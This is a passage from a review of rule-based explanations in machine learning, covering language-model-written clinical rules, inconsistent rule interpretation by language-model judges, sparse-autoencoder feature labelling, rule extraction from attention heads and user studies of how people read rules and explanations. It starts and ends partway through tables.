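| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 47.8% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 59.8% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 50.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 74.9% |

The paper describes MHL as performing comparably to the best methods. This is roughly true for critical care but not for depression, where LightGBM was nearly 13 points more accurate with 3,000 cases. The paper relies mainly on F1. A program that labels everyone positive gets an F1 of 0.667 on evenly split data, and MHL never reached that score on depression in this comparison.

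MHL's best result was with ten critical care patients, where it beat the next method by about six points. The language model's medical knowledge probably helped. Accuracy was 57.1% with only the statistical summary, 58.3% with only the model's suggestions and 64.1% with both.

MHL also seemed to perform better when one outcome was rare. With 1,000 critical care cases and 50 negatives for every positive, it was right 67.5% of the time, while most other methods classified nearly everyone as negative. But Xu and colleagues did not correct those methods for the imbalance, for example by lowering the threshold, and they told the language model not to give almost everyone the same answer.

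The choice of language model affected which people the rules flagged. With the same 1,000 training cases on depression, the rules written by GPT-5.5 flagged about 81% of people without depression, and those written by Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged about 50%. GPT-5.5's rules also caught more of the people with depression (90% compared with 72%), and the two sets of rules had similar F1 scores. The builder chooses the language model, and a reader can't see that choice in the finished rules.

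Anyone can run the finished code and see which line produced an answer, but the comments are less reliable. The automatic checks confirm that the code loads and has the right form, but not that the medical reasons in the comments are correct, so a comment can be wrong even when its line of code works. Xu and colleagues have not tested the method on images or free text, and they expect the rules to become hard to read when there are many variables.

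### Conditions judged by a language model

For free text, the language model usually has to stay involved. In RLIE, a language model proposes up to ten rules in ordinary English for tasks such as spotting fake reviews. It then judges each rule against each text, giving +1 if the rule points to "fake", −1 if it points to "genuine" and 0 if it doesn't apply. A logistic regression combines the answers:

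probability of "fake" = σ(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …)

Each *z* is a judgement, each *w* is the weight the regression learned for that rule, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues also gave the language model the rules and let it reach the verdict itself. This often lowered accuracy, and adding the weights did not reliably restore it. They conclude that language models are good at proposing rules but less reliable at combining them.

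In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) divide the work similarly. Their system turns a company's written policy into narrow questions, which small language models answer, and ordinary code, which counts, applies exceptions and reaches the verdict. A policy such as "escalate after three complaints" becomes one question, asked about each message, and an exact count. On four policy tasks, the system was usually more accurate than the alternatives they tried. Its verdicts also barely changed across repeated runs, whereas large reasoning models changed a substantial share of theirs.

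In both systems, an auditor can trace a verdict to the answers behind it. For example, the auditor can see that the system rejected a review because the model labeled it "overly general", but not why the model gave it that label. Stable answers don't reveal the reason either, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### "Severe symptoms"

Suppose two nurses apply the rule "IF aged over 65 AND severe symptoms THEN admit to hospital" to a 70-year-old who has a fever and gets breathless on the stairs but not at rest. One calls his symptoms severe and admits him, while the other sends him home, and both have followed the rule. They can settle the first condition by checking his age, but deciding whether his symptoms are severe takes the kind of judgement that rules were supposed to remove.

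The same thing happens when language models apply the rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of "minimize harm", which a model could take to mean only physical harm, or to include emotional and reputational harm, or could read differently at different times. They compare this with American law, where courts can strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if it doesn't tell people clearly enough what it forbids.

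Even a single model can apply the same rule differently depending on whether it sees other rules alongside it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, took 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six language models judged whether 500 conversations broke these rules, seeing each rule either alone or with the other 56. In one conversation, an AI system said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the conversation broke that rule, but it found no violation when it saw all 57.

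Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings. The rate was almost always lower when the model was given all the rules. The models added up their own answers almost perfectly, so the difference came from how they applied each rule.

Liao and colleagues also compared each model's judgement of the whole set of rules with the result implied by its separate judgements of each rule, counting a single violation as breaking the set. The two disagreed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase would happen even if context made no difference, because a judge that wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time will report at least one in 68% of cases after 57 independent checks. The comparison of each rule judged alone and alongside others is better evidence that context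 matters.

Neither reading is necessarily right. Lawyers often interpret one provision in light of the others, and a rule about being thorough may properly soften a rule about being brief. But lawyers have to argue for such a reading, whereas the models applied one without flagging it. This study and the work by He and colleagues both measured agreement among models, so they can't show how often two nurses would disagree.

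### Making conditions less open to judgement

The hospital could define its terms by replacing "severe symptoms" with "breathing rate of 30 or more a minute OR blood oxygen below 92%", and the two nurses would then agree. Someone still has to use judgement to choose those thresholds, but they do so once, in public, for every patient. Definitions also exclude cases that an experienced nurse would catch, such as an exhausted patient with a breathing rate of 29. For conditions such as "misleading" or "rude", there may be nothing to measure.

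Rewriting rules can help even without numbers. In one study, He and colleagues used a program to revise ambiguous rules and, separately, told the models which method of interpretation to follow. Both steps reduced disagreement, measured by entropy, across 5,000 real requests to chatbots. For yes-or-no answers, entropy is 1 when a panel splits evenly and 0 when it is unanimous. A panel of ten that splits nine to one scores 0.47.

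Liao and colleagues used a similar program on their 57 rules. The two best revisions added rules stating which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They removed the inconsistency in 18% and 21% of new conversations and introduced it in 4%. Training one of the models to be consistent cut its rate of inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Telling the models to go through the rules one at a time helped three of them and made two worse.

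Before relying on a condition, a hospital can also test whether people apply it in the same way. Suppose two nurses each call 20 of 100 patients severe, and they agree on 84 patients. That sounds high, but by chance alone they would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). The kappa statistic corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

The nurses achieve only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, so the condition needs a better definition or the staff need more training. High agreement wouldn't prove that the condition was right, since everyone can make the same mistake. This is a particular risk when the panel is one language model given several prompts.

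Keeping the rules as versioned code makes any remaining judgement easier to trace. MHL keeps every version of its program and the stated reason for each change. In one test, the hospital data switched from an older set of sepsis criteria to a newer one, and only 40 new patients were available. MHL revised its existing rules, and a reviewer could compare the two versions line by line. However, the revised rules were right only 58.9% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for the other methods after they adapted to the same change.

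Version control works less well for a condition that a language model evaluates. The code may stay the same while the provider replaces the model, and the new model may classify different cases as "severe". To reconstruct a decision later, the hospital would need to have kept the exact question, the model version and the model's answer.

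## Replacing the inspection of examples with rules inside language models

Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out how it judges whether a rule's condition holds. They usually interpret an internal feature by reading examples of text. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) proposes extracting rules from the model instead.

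### How a feature gets its label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. A single position in that list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

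list of numbers ≈ *f*₁ × direction 1 + *f*₂ × direction 2 + …

Each direction is an internal feature, and each *f* is the activation of one feature, or how strongly that feature is present at the token. Training rewards an accurate sum that uses few features, so most activations are zero for any given token. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

The autoencoder's features come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model writes down what those texts have in common. If the feature activates most strongly on the tokens "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), so language models now write most of the labels.

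Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected 30 features by hand in each layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. They judged 80% of the features interpretable on average, with a range of 60% to 97% across layers. They add that human judgement may be flawed.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) calls this way of labelling subjective and notes that it has no statistical guarantees. The reader decides how broadly to state the pattern and which exceptions to overlook, so another reader might have written "school subjects".

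### When examples mislead

The label can also depend on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, a Google language model. Each collection of text suggested a different meaning:

| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
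| Questions from Quora | The meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | An event on a particular date |
| Novels | Somebody taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Similar sentences have similar activations in BERT, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit. Sparse autoencoders may find cleaner features, but researchers usually label those features using the same kind of evidence.

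*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 300 labels tested came from the 0.6% that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. Neurons fired on 64% of the test texts that fitted their labels (precision), and the labels covered only 50% of the texts on which the neurons fired (recall). Choosing neurons by their labels gave little more control over the model's answers than choosing them at random.

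A neuron's label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The usual test compares the activations predicted from the label with the neuron's actual activations on five top examples and five random texts. None of these texts is likely to contain "2001", so the test would probably miss the mistake.

The wording of the labels can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Over 30% of the labels in GPT-4's collection contain the phrase "related to", which doesn't specify how close the relation must be. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead.

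### Tests of newer labels

Automatic labelling still has these problems in 2026. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied features of Google's Gemma-3-27B that had topic labels and fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence. In a late layer, they failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 30.1% of Serbian ones. Selecting features that worked in English and Russian exaggerates the gap with Serbian, but it can't explain why the features missed more Serbian sentences in Cyrillic script (34.6%) than the same sentences in Latin script (25.6%). An auditor who relied on a label such as "political leaders" would not know about these failures.

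Kim and colleagues had three experts assess the automatic labels of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B. They rated between 45% and 51% of the features as well explained, but these percentages are rough because each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about 100 features, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest much less accurately. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. One expert, who read the automatic labels before the examples, rejected the label "missing" because few texts seemed to match, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted".

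The scores for labels can be unreliable as well. In one common test, a language model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The language models scored 83.8%, averaged over cases where the right answer was yes and cases where it was no. A rule that ignored the label and said "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 97.9%. The rule worked because the texts were cropped around the token with the strongest activation.

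Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and found little sign that the language models used this shortcut. The labels also had some predictive value. On new texts without the shortcut, one system's predicted and real activations had a correlation of 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends a more careful approach, which is to treat a label as a hypothesis and test it on new texts, including near misses. However, there is no ground truth for the correct label, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the expert explanations used as a reference can be subjective or incomplete.

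### How attention becomes pairs of features

Friedman and colleagues study attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and those before it, in shares that add up to 1. It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their shares.

The method starts with two dictionaries, one for the features entering the head and one for those leaving it. Substituting the first into the head's own calculation gives the activation of an output feature at token *t*:

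activation = σ( Σ *a*(*t*,*i*) × *f*ₖ(*i*) × value(*k*) )

The sum covers every token *i* up to *t* and every input feature *k*. The share of attention on token *i* is *a*(*t*,*i*), the activation of feature *k* there is *f*ₖ(*i*), and σ normally turns a negative total into zero. The score value(*k*) is positive if feature *k* promotes the output feature and negative if *k* suppresses it.

The attention shares can be broken down in the same way:

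*a*(*t*,*i*) is proportional to exp( Σ *f*_q(*t*) × *f*ₖ(*i*) × attention(*q*,*k*) )

This sum covers every pair of a "query" feature *q* at the current token and a "key" feature *k* at token *i*. A pair's attention score shows how strongly it draws the head's attention to token *i*. Both kinds of score are calculated from the model's weights and the dictionaries, without reading any texts. The derivation leaves out whatever the input dictionary failed to reconstruct.

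### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

A pair of query and key features gives a skip-gram rule if its attention score is high and the key feature's value score is positive. Under this rule, the output feature should fire when the current token has the query feature and an earlier token has the key feature. For example, one feature in the first layer follows the rule "If … then", firing on "then" when "If" appears anywhere earlier.

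An absence rule says that something in the text stops a feature from firing. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", so it seems to mark the end of a web address. But "twitter" attracts more attention than "://" does. The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter". Suppose both features have an activation of 1, and the rest of the attention goes to tokens that contribute nothing:

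| Text | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "twitter" | 60% | none | 0.6 × 0.119 = 0.071 |
| With "twitter" | 20% | 60% | 0.2 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 = 0.020 |

The attention shares are invented, but they show how "twitter" can suppress the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone who reads the top examples sees a list of web addresses and has no reason to wonder which ones are missing. Kim and colleagues found a similar exception in a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", but not on "state", which activated a different feature. An expert noticed the exception only by comparing the two features.

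A counting rule depends on how often something appears. Suppose an attention head attends only to a marker at the start of the text and to each occurrence of the token "games", all with equal scores. One "games" gets 1/2 of the attention, two together get 2/3, and three get 3/4. A feature that fires only when "games" gets more than 0.7 of the attention would need at least three occurrences. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature whose activation tends to rise as "games" is repeated. Counting rules can also arise when one pattern promotes a feature and another suppresses it, so that activation depends on which pattern appears more often. The researchers give only a few examples of counting and don't estimate how common it is.

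### Choosing the rules and testing them

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. To shorten the list, the program takes the 100 key features with the highest value scores for an output feature, then the 100 query features with the highest attention scores for each key. It ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways:

- **By weight:** multiply the pair's attention score by the key feature's value score.
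- **By gradient:** calculate how much the output feature's activation would change if the pair's attention score changed slightly, averaged over some training texts.

For "If … then", the first method gives 0.132 × 0.139, or about 0.018. But the leading pairs for the same feature also include "Both" with what appear to be features for the 69th and 81st positions in a text, although the test passages were only 64 tokens long. Weights alone don't show whether a pair ever occurs. Ranking by gradient solves this problem, but it uses examples again, so the choice of texts can still affect which rules rank highest.

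Friedman's team tested skip-gram rules on 100 random features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. For each feature, they used the texts that activated it most and random texts where it didn't fire. The paper's main text gives the sample size as 100 of each, but its appendix gives 150. The rules predicted that a feature would fire if a text contained any of the pairs chosen for it.

The paper graphs its results by layer without giving exact figures. F1 was generally lower in the higher layers, where features also needed more rules. Adding rules improved the predictions overall. Ranking by gradient found more of the cases where a feature fired, with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, but it doesn't define what score counts as "well".

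The test was fairly easy. It compared the strongest activations with random texts, which, according to the appendix, rarely catches a rule that is too broad. The rule "://" followed by "com" gives wrong predictions for Twitter addresses, but a random sample may contain none. Precision also counted as perfect if the rules never predicted that a feature would fire.

### How common are absence rules?

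The paper describes this in several ways:

| Where in the paper | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Over a quarter | First-layer features with an absence rule |
| Introduction | Over a third | Skip-gram features with at least one suppressing feature, apparently in the first layer |
| Results | A majority | Skip-gram features with a suppressing feature |
| Appendix | Grows in higher layers | Share of each layer's features with a suppressing feature |
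| Results, chart | 5% to 25% | Texts matching a skip-gram rule that also contain the suppressing feature |

The appendix may explain how a minority in the first layer can become a majority overall, but it doesn't explain why the abstract and introduction differ. The results section and the appendix also use different criteria for choosing each feature's main pair, so they may not count the same features.

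All but the last figure show how many features could be suppressed, based on the weights. A feature is counted if just one of the 24,576 input features attracts more attention and has a negative value score, even one as small as −0.007. The last figure is a better guide to how often this matters in ordinary text. Adding one to four copies of a suppressing token to the start of a text lowered activations in the first layer, which shows that suppression does happen.

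### What becomes objective, and what still needs a reader

Two analysts who use the same model, dictionaries, ranking method and training texts get the same rules in the same order. A program can also test those rules on new texts without anyone having to decide what "related to" means.

Different dictionaries could produce different rules for the same head. Friedman and colleagues trained a separate output dictionary of 2,048 features for each head, whereas Kissane and colleagues trained one for all the heads in a layer. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the best units for the purpose.

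The extracted rules also do not extend to the model's predictions. The paper illustrates the idea with the rule that a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English". But the rules it actually extracts lead to a numbered output feature that has no formal description. Finding out what that feature does may require inspecting examples again, which the paper suggests as one option.

In the first layer, input features correspond closely to tokens, so the rules' conditions are easy to name. In later layers, the features depend on everything the model has already computed, including the output of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Friedman and colleagues say that rules can leave out the feed-forward layers, but that the resulting descriptions will be incomplete.

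Finally, a person still has to interpret a long list of rules. The top pairs for one feature combine "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". The paper labels these as contexts related to automobiles, but another reader might choose "road safety". The list comes from the model's weights, which makes it a better basis for a label than a handful of texts, but the label is still a matter of interpretation.

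### Attempts on larger models

Several projects have applied related ideas to larger models, but none of those described here extracts all three kinds of rule from one.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) come closest to general written rules in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs to predict where each attention head attends. They measured the overlap between head and program by dividing the attention the two had in common by the total that either covered. If a head gives 70% to the first token and 30% to the previous one, and the program gives everything to the first, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. On simple children's stories, the best programs averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B.

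Those programs could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without significantly hurting the models' answers on standard tests. But in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, deleting the first third or more of those heads worked about as well, which weakens this evidence. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one written for a different head. The programs also describe only where a head attends, not which features it produces.

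*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention into pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic. When a prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", the model added "Sally". The researchers traced this partly to a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. After they removed the feature's effect on attention to "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. But the method explains only one prompt at a time, and researchers still have to look for suppression, the basis of absence rules, by hand.

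The method in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) could help with the missing descriptions of output features. It uses the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to work out which tokens a feature makes more likely. In the two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set after inspecting features by hand, and the remaining features would have to be described another way.

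Anthropic's researchers are still building inspection tools. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive display that helps people investigate how individual attention heads behave across large amounts of text.

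## How people read rules and other explanations

Two people can understand a rule differently even when it states exactly what a model does. For example, one loan officer may read a bank's rule "IF income below 20,000 AND savings below 5,000 THEN default", with a confidence of 80%, to mean that eight in ten such applicants default. Another may read it to mean that eight in ten defaulters have low incomes and low savings, which is a different claim and may be false.

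Kliegr and colleagues reviewed twenty cognitive biases and related habits of thought that could cause misreadings like this, and suggested ways to counter them. Their evidence comes from psychology experiments on other topics. They did not test whether it applies to how people read rule models, so they present the review as a starting point for such tests.

### Four ways to misread a rule

People tend to give too little weight to sample size. The review's example is two rules about films:

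- IF a film came out in 2006 AND is in English THEN its rating is good (confidence 80%, support 10%)
- IF a film came out in 2006 AND John Smith directed it THEN its rating is good (confidence 90%, support 1%)

Many readers would probably trust the second rule more, although it is based on a tenth as much evidence. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. The small hospital would, because a lopsided result is more likely with few births, but only 22% of people chose it.

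The remedy is to show counts, such as "100 films match the first rule, and 80 of them have a good rating." (This treats support as the share of films that the rule covers, though the review defines it differently elsewhere.) On the same scale, the second rule covers 10 films and is correct for 9 of them. Kliegr and colleagues also suggest giving a range for the confidence. A standard formula, the 95% Wilson interval, gives 71% to 87% for the first rule and 60% to 98% for the second, so we can't tell from these data which rule is more reliable.

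People can also misread the word "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not just colleagues who are also friends. In one experiment that the review describes, about a quarter of people read "and" in this wider sense when the researchers meant the narrower one. Suppose 300 of the bank's customers have low incomes, 250 have low savings and 100 have both. The rule covers 100 people, but someone using the wider sense would think it covers 450. Each extra condition would then seem to widen the rule when it narrows it. Kliegr and colleagues recommend clearer wording, such as "the applicant earns less than 20,000 and also has savings below 5,000".

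The second loan officer's mistake is called confusion of the inverse. The rule covers 80 defaulters, so if 200 customers defaulted, only 40% of defaulters had low incomes and low savings. In one experiment, about half of the participants gave estimates that in most cases fitted the inverse of the probability they were asked for. In another study, training in probability did not eliminate the error, so the review again recommends clearer wording.

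Confirmation bias affects which rules people take seriously. A loan officer who already believes that young people are bad risks may remember the one rule that supports this and overlook three that don't. The danger is greater when rules in a set conflict, because readers can nearly always find one they agree with. In one study, the share of people who showed a closely related bias fell from 50% to 27.5% when they were told to look for evidence on both sides. Software could encourage this by showing conflicting rules together and letting people revise their choices later.

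Some of the twenty effects lead to opposite predictions. People often want extra information even when it can't affect their decision, which suggests that they would prefer a rule with more conditions. But weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less. In a forensic experiment, people who saw weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty, so a weak extra condition might make a rule less convincing. Researchers would have to test rules on people to find out which effect is stronger.

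### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, asked online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada which of two rules they found more plausible, and how strongly. Two kinds of program learned the rules on four subjects, and the researchers paired short rules with longer ones that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible based on its smell alone, while the longer rule used its broad gills, smooth stalk above the ring, single ring and brown spore print.

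The correlation below would be positive if people preferred longer rules and negative if they preferred shorter ones:

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The study's results were statistically significant only for cities and mushrooms, and in both cases people preferred longer rules. Programs such as RIPPER and CORELS favour short rules, but readers may not find these more convincing, and a redundant condition may even reassure them.

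Misreading "and" could explain the preference for longer rules, since each extra condition would then seem to make the rule apply to more cases. To test this, the researchers gave a new group extra screening questions that people could answer correctly only if they understood "and" in the strict sense. The share who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The harder screening probably also removed careless participants, so misreading "and" may not account for the whole change.

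The researchers chose subjects on which participants could understand a rule but not reliably judge whether it was true. Experts may react differently, but they don't necessarily prefer short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a model that displayed a weight for every variable. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand on a subject they were expected to know and smaller ones easier on an unfamiliar subject.

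### Do counts fix the neglect of sample size?

In another experiment, relevant to the remedy for neglecting sample size, they repeated the test on film ratings but told participants how many films each rule covered, how many it got right, and the resulting percentage. In one pair, one rule was correct for 518 of the 995 films it covered (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%).

When people saw these figures, they preferred rules with higher confidence (a correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.00 without them). Seeing the counts did not make people favour rules with more evidence behind them, as support still had no significant effect (−0.08, compared with −0.07).

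The test was imperfect because participants saw percentages next to the counts and could ignore the counts. Nobody tested the ranges that the review also recommends. More evidence also isn't always a reason to find a rule plausible. If a rule is right 52% of the time across 995 films, the large count mostly makes it more certain that the rule is poor. A fairer test would pair rules like "80 of 100" and "9 of 10".

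### What slows readers down

Finding a rule plausible is different from being able to use it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly and accurately people could apply rule sets. They wrote the rules by hand but told participants that a machine learning system had learned what various aliens liked to eat or which medicines they needed. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

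Participants worked out what the system would recommend, checked a recommendation against the rules, and judged whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. The researchers varied the length of the rule sets, how often conditions reappeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that a reader has to work out before applying a rule. For example, a bank might define "financially stretched" as "income below 20,000 or savings below 5,000", then use the phrase in several rules.

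New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds. Greater length added around 10 seconds, and repeating conditions made no significant difference. People were about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had a name than when its conditions were written out every time. Naming a concept to shorten the rules may therefore make them slower to use. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts may make it harder to scan for the relevant facts.

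None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. But people made more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed fact than when working out a recommendation. Refused loan applicants face the harder kind of question when they ask whether a different income or more savings would have changed the decision.

These results come from people who were fairly good at the task. The researchers recruited 900 participants but analysed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Mistakes would probably be more common among bank customers or defendants, who don't have to pass a test first.

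### The asthma rule

A reader can understand every word of a rule, apply it correctly and still draw a dangerous conclusion. The best-known example comes from a project in the 1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on it, described the case with colleagues in a 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. One program learned a rule that amounted to:

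IF the patient has asthma THEN the risk of death is lower

The rule was true of the data, in which patients with asthma who caught pneumonia died less often than other patients. Doctors knew this was because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that it brought their risk below that of the others. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

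The case is a good argument for readable models, because a doctor could at least see the problem in a rule. The researchers had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate and had probably learned the same pattern. They decided not to use the networks on patients, partly because the networks might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed.

But it took medical knowledge to see this. A programmer could have read the same rule and concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia, or that the program had made a mistake. Neither the rule nor its confidence indicates the role of intensive care. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the engineers who build models often lack knowledge of the field, while the experts who have it are often unfamiliar with the statistics.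 A readable model lets these experts contribute, provided somebody shows it to them.

### Rules as explanations of loan decisions

The more recent experiments with rules mostly use them to explain an opaque model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications and paid them a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no help. A second saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information with one of these explanations:

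- three similar applications
- SHAP values
- a rule from Anchors
- three sets of changes that would have reversed the prediction (counterfactuals)

After eight practice cases, each participant decided on another eight. Cau and Spano deliberately included three cases the forest got wrong, more than expected from its test accuracy of 83%, to see whether people would follow it anyway.

Cau and Spano had predicted that SHAP would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the planned test found no significant advantage. A later analysis found that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but it was unplanned, so another study would need to confirm the result. Nearly all of the gain seems to have come from people rejecting wrong predictions, since the estimated effect on accuracy was close to zero when the forest was right. Cau and Spano instead emphasise that counterfactuals made people rely more on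 correct predictions.

Rules had no clear effect on accuracy. In written comments, 12 people called them useful and easy to understand, and 12 others complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. Both groups saw rules for the same eight loan applications. Both reactions are reasonable, because an anchor gives clear conditions but doesn't explain why they should matter for repaying a loan.

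The forest's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people agreed with the forest's prediction were more than three times as high when its confidence was high. In the eight main cases, however, only two of the four high-confidence predictions were correct.

### Better understanding, less trust

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared six ways of displaying an explanation. The 438 participants saw the decisions of a loan model that was more likely to approve men than women. For each of seven applications, they answered questions about the decision, which variable mattered most, and which variables pushed the model towards yes or no. They also rated how much they trusted the model:

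| Display | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, as a waterfall chart | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, as a single bar | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5, a table of contributions | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Graphs of what happens when one variable changes | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 53.9 |

Anchors, the only rule-based display, had the lowest comprehension score. But the questions favoured the other methods, because LIME, SHAP and ELI5 directly show how much each variable contributed and in which direction, whereas an anchor only lists conditions, without ranking them. Anchors might have done much better if the researchers had asked what the model would do with another applicant who met the same conditions. The low score shows that people couldn't work out individual contributions from an anchor, but it doesn't show that they misunderstood the rule.

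People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28). Perceived bias explained most of this link. People with higher comprehension scores were more likely to think the model was unfair, and people who thought so trusted it less. Since the model was unfair, lower trust was sensible. A bank that judged its explanations by how much customers trusted them could choose one that hid the unfairness.

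Follow-up experiments with 380 more people support this reading. Making the model fairer increased trust, but so did changing the display to make bias less noticeable while the model stayed just as biased. Kaufman and colleagues also found that people were poor judges of their own understanding, with a correlation of only 0.33 between how well they thought they understood the model and how well they did on the questions.

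### Using an explanation without finding the rule

Readers of an attribution have to work out the model's rule themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this by showing 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. One class had a peak in a particular stretch of the line, and the other had a valley there. The stretch moved from line to line, and other peaks and valleys made it hard to spot, so a heatmap marked it.

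The heatmaps covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, depending on the group. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used:

| Correctness of heatmap | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
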